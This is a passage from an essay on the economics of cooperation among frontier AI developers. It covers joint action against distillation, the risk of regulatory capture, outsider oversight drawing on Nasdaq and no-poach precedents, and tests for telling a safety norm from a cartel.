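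| Practice | Who gains most when developers follow it | Who gains when one of them stops |
|---|---|---|
| Not recruiting each other's staff (2005–09) | Employers | Their staff |
| Testing models before release | The public | The company, which saves time |
| Reporting incidents | Victims and people at risk of similar incidents | The company, which avoids embarrassment |
| Acting together against copying | Developers of the copied models | Copiers and customers who want cheaper models |
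| Keeping methods secret | The company with the better method | Rivals and outside researchers |
| Supporting licences or audits | Disputed | Disputed |

The categories overlap. Developers also gain from each other's testing, because one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them. Secrecy can protect the public if a method would help someone build something dangerous, but it also makes skipped precautions harder to detect.

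### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum. They wanted to catch Chinese competitors copying American models through distillation, which breaches the companies' terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused several Chinese start-ups of doing this covertly, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. American officials estimate that such copying costs American AI developers billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

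Cooperation against suspicious accounts should be easy to sustain. A developer that hears about such an account protects its own revenue by blocking it, so nobody has to press it to act. But reporting an incident usually hurts the company that reports it, which may be why Google said nothing publicly about its own incident until a newspaper asked.

The public may still gain something, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards and slower copying would give software companies longer to prepare. But customers would lose cheaper alternatives, and some distillation is ordinary research, such as Stanford's Alpaca, an early example. The case for joint action is therefore stronger for a model that can break into computers than for one that mainly writes advertisements.

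### Protection or a barrier to entry?

Support for regulation is harder to classify. The plans that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis published in mid-2026 all called for independent testing of frontier models before release, according to The Next Web. They also called for a single body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Critics warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

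David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made the same charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53. The law's strictest requirements apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Posner's discussion of statutes sets out a general reason economists have to be suspicious. A company that stands to gain a lot from a law will pay for lobbying, while each member of the public may lose too little to bother resisting, even if the combined loss is large. Even legislators who want to help the public will hear more from the companies.

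Thomas, who wants a self-regulatory body under government supervision, answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would add little to the barrier to entry. This is convincing for the largest developers. If compliance costs $20 million, it adds 1 per cent to a budget of $2 billion, but 40 per cent to a budget of $50 million. His argument therefore works only if the rules exempt smaller companies. He would base the thresholds for coverage on computing power, revenue and research spending, and let potential entrants object in public to rules that might exclude them.

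Thomas's argument about cost doesn't help open-weight developers with rules they can't obey however much they spend. A company that sells access to its model can cut off a dangerous user, but a company that has published the weights can't. A law requiring every frontier developer to be able to withdraw its model would in effect ban open-weight models at the frontier. Such a ban might protect the public from a dangerous model, but closed developers would certainly benefit because they would no longer compete with free models there.

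Some of the developers' proposals would hurt the developers themselves. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders and help others catch up. SB 53 is weak evidence for the charge that the leaders are shutting out small companies. That would be more likely to happen if a later law lowered the thresholds, or if the leaders decided which tests a newcomer has to pass.

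### Giving outsiders some power

The Nasdaq stock market shows the risk of leaving rules to an industry. Until 1997, prices there generally moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which cost investors money. The dealers belonged to a self-regulatory organisation that was supposed to police them. When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the biggest stocks began quoting odd eighths almost at once.

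Publicity can therefore break a norm that depends on outsiders not noticing it. The 2010 settlement over recruiting also used publicity, requiring the companies to tell employees about certain remaining agreements not to recruit and to report any violations to the Justice Department every year. AI developers could publish their agreements with each other, even if they keep the details of a security weakness secret. An independent evaluator can check what they don't publish, but outsiders benefit only if the evaluator can publish its findings and the developer can't replace it with a more agreeable one.

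Liability gives outsiders a claim of their own, but it was a weak deterrent in the recruiting case. If the employers saved roughly what their workers lost, they kept most of the gain even after paying the settlements. Triple damages would make such a pact unprofitable if the companies expected to pay them more than one time in three. But Thomas points out that AI developers will discount the risk of a lawsuit after a catastrophe, because they couldn't pay the damages. Liability is better suited to harms whose damages a company can pay, such as a break-in by one of its agents.

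Thomas also discusses a proposal to protect companies from some lawsuits if they join a private governing body that the government has certified. If the body lost its certificate because of one member's safety lapse, every member would lose the protection. Like the cities in Greif's account of medieval trade, members would have a reason to police each other for the benefit of outsiders. Thomas objects that some of these bodies would be too small for peer pressure to work. Members would also have a reason to hide each other's lapses, so the scheme would need its own inspectors.

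Outsiders could also have seats on the body that makes the rules. After the Nasdaq scandal, the Securities and Exchange Commission required more diverse boards, including seats for the public. Thomas would give each AI company a seat and add government-approved independent directors. He admits that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers. Choosing representatives is easier for some harms than others. Organisations that AI agents have broken into could nominate someone, but a global catastrophe would affect everyone, so no interest group could represent all those affected.

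### Telling a safety norm from a cartel

The 2010 settlement offers a practical test because it still allowed companies to promise not to recruit each other's staff when a legitimate joint project made this reasonably necessary. A written contract of this kind had to identify the project, cover only the employees the companies expected to take part, and state when the restriction would end. The original pacts met none of these requirements.

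An observer could apply the same test to an agreement to hold back AI models. Suppose several developers agree to delay any model that can break into a specified kind of industrial control system until an outside laboratory confirms that the model's safeguards work, and they publish the agreement and the test. Outsiders can then see what danger the delay addresses and when it should end. If the developers instead agreed privately to release models "at a responsible pace", with no test or end date, outsiders could not distinguish the agreement from one to limit competition.

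How a group enforces its norms is further evidence of whom they serve. A group that punishes careless members, including large ones, is probably serious about safety. If it overlooks their accidents but quickly punishes anyone who cuts prices, it is behaving like a cartel. Profits are a less reliable guide, because a real safety delay might also let members charge more for the models already on sale. But if a narrower restriction would protect the public equally well, the rest of the restriction probably serves the members.
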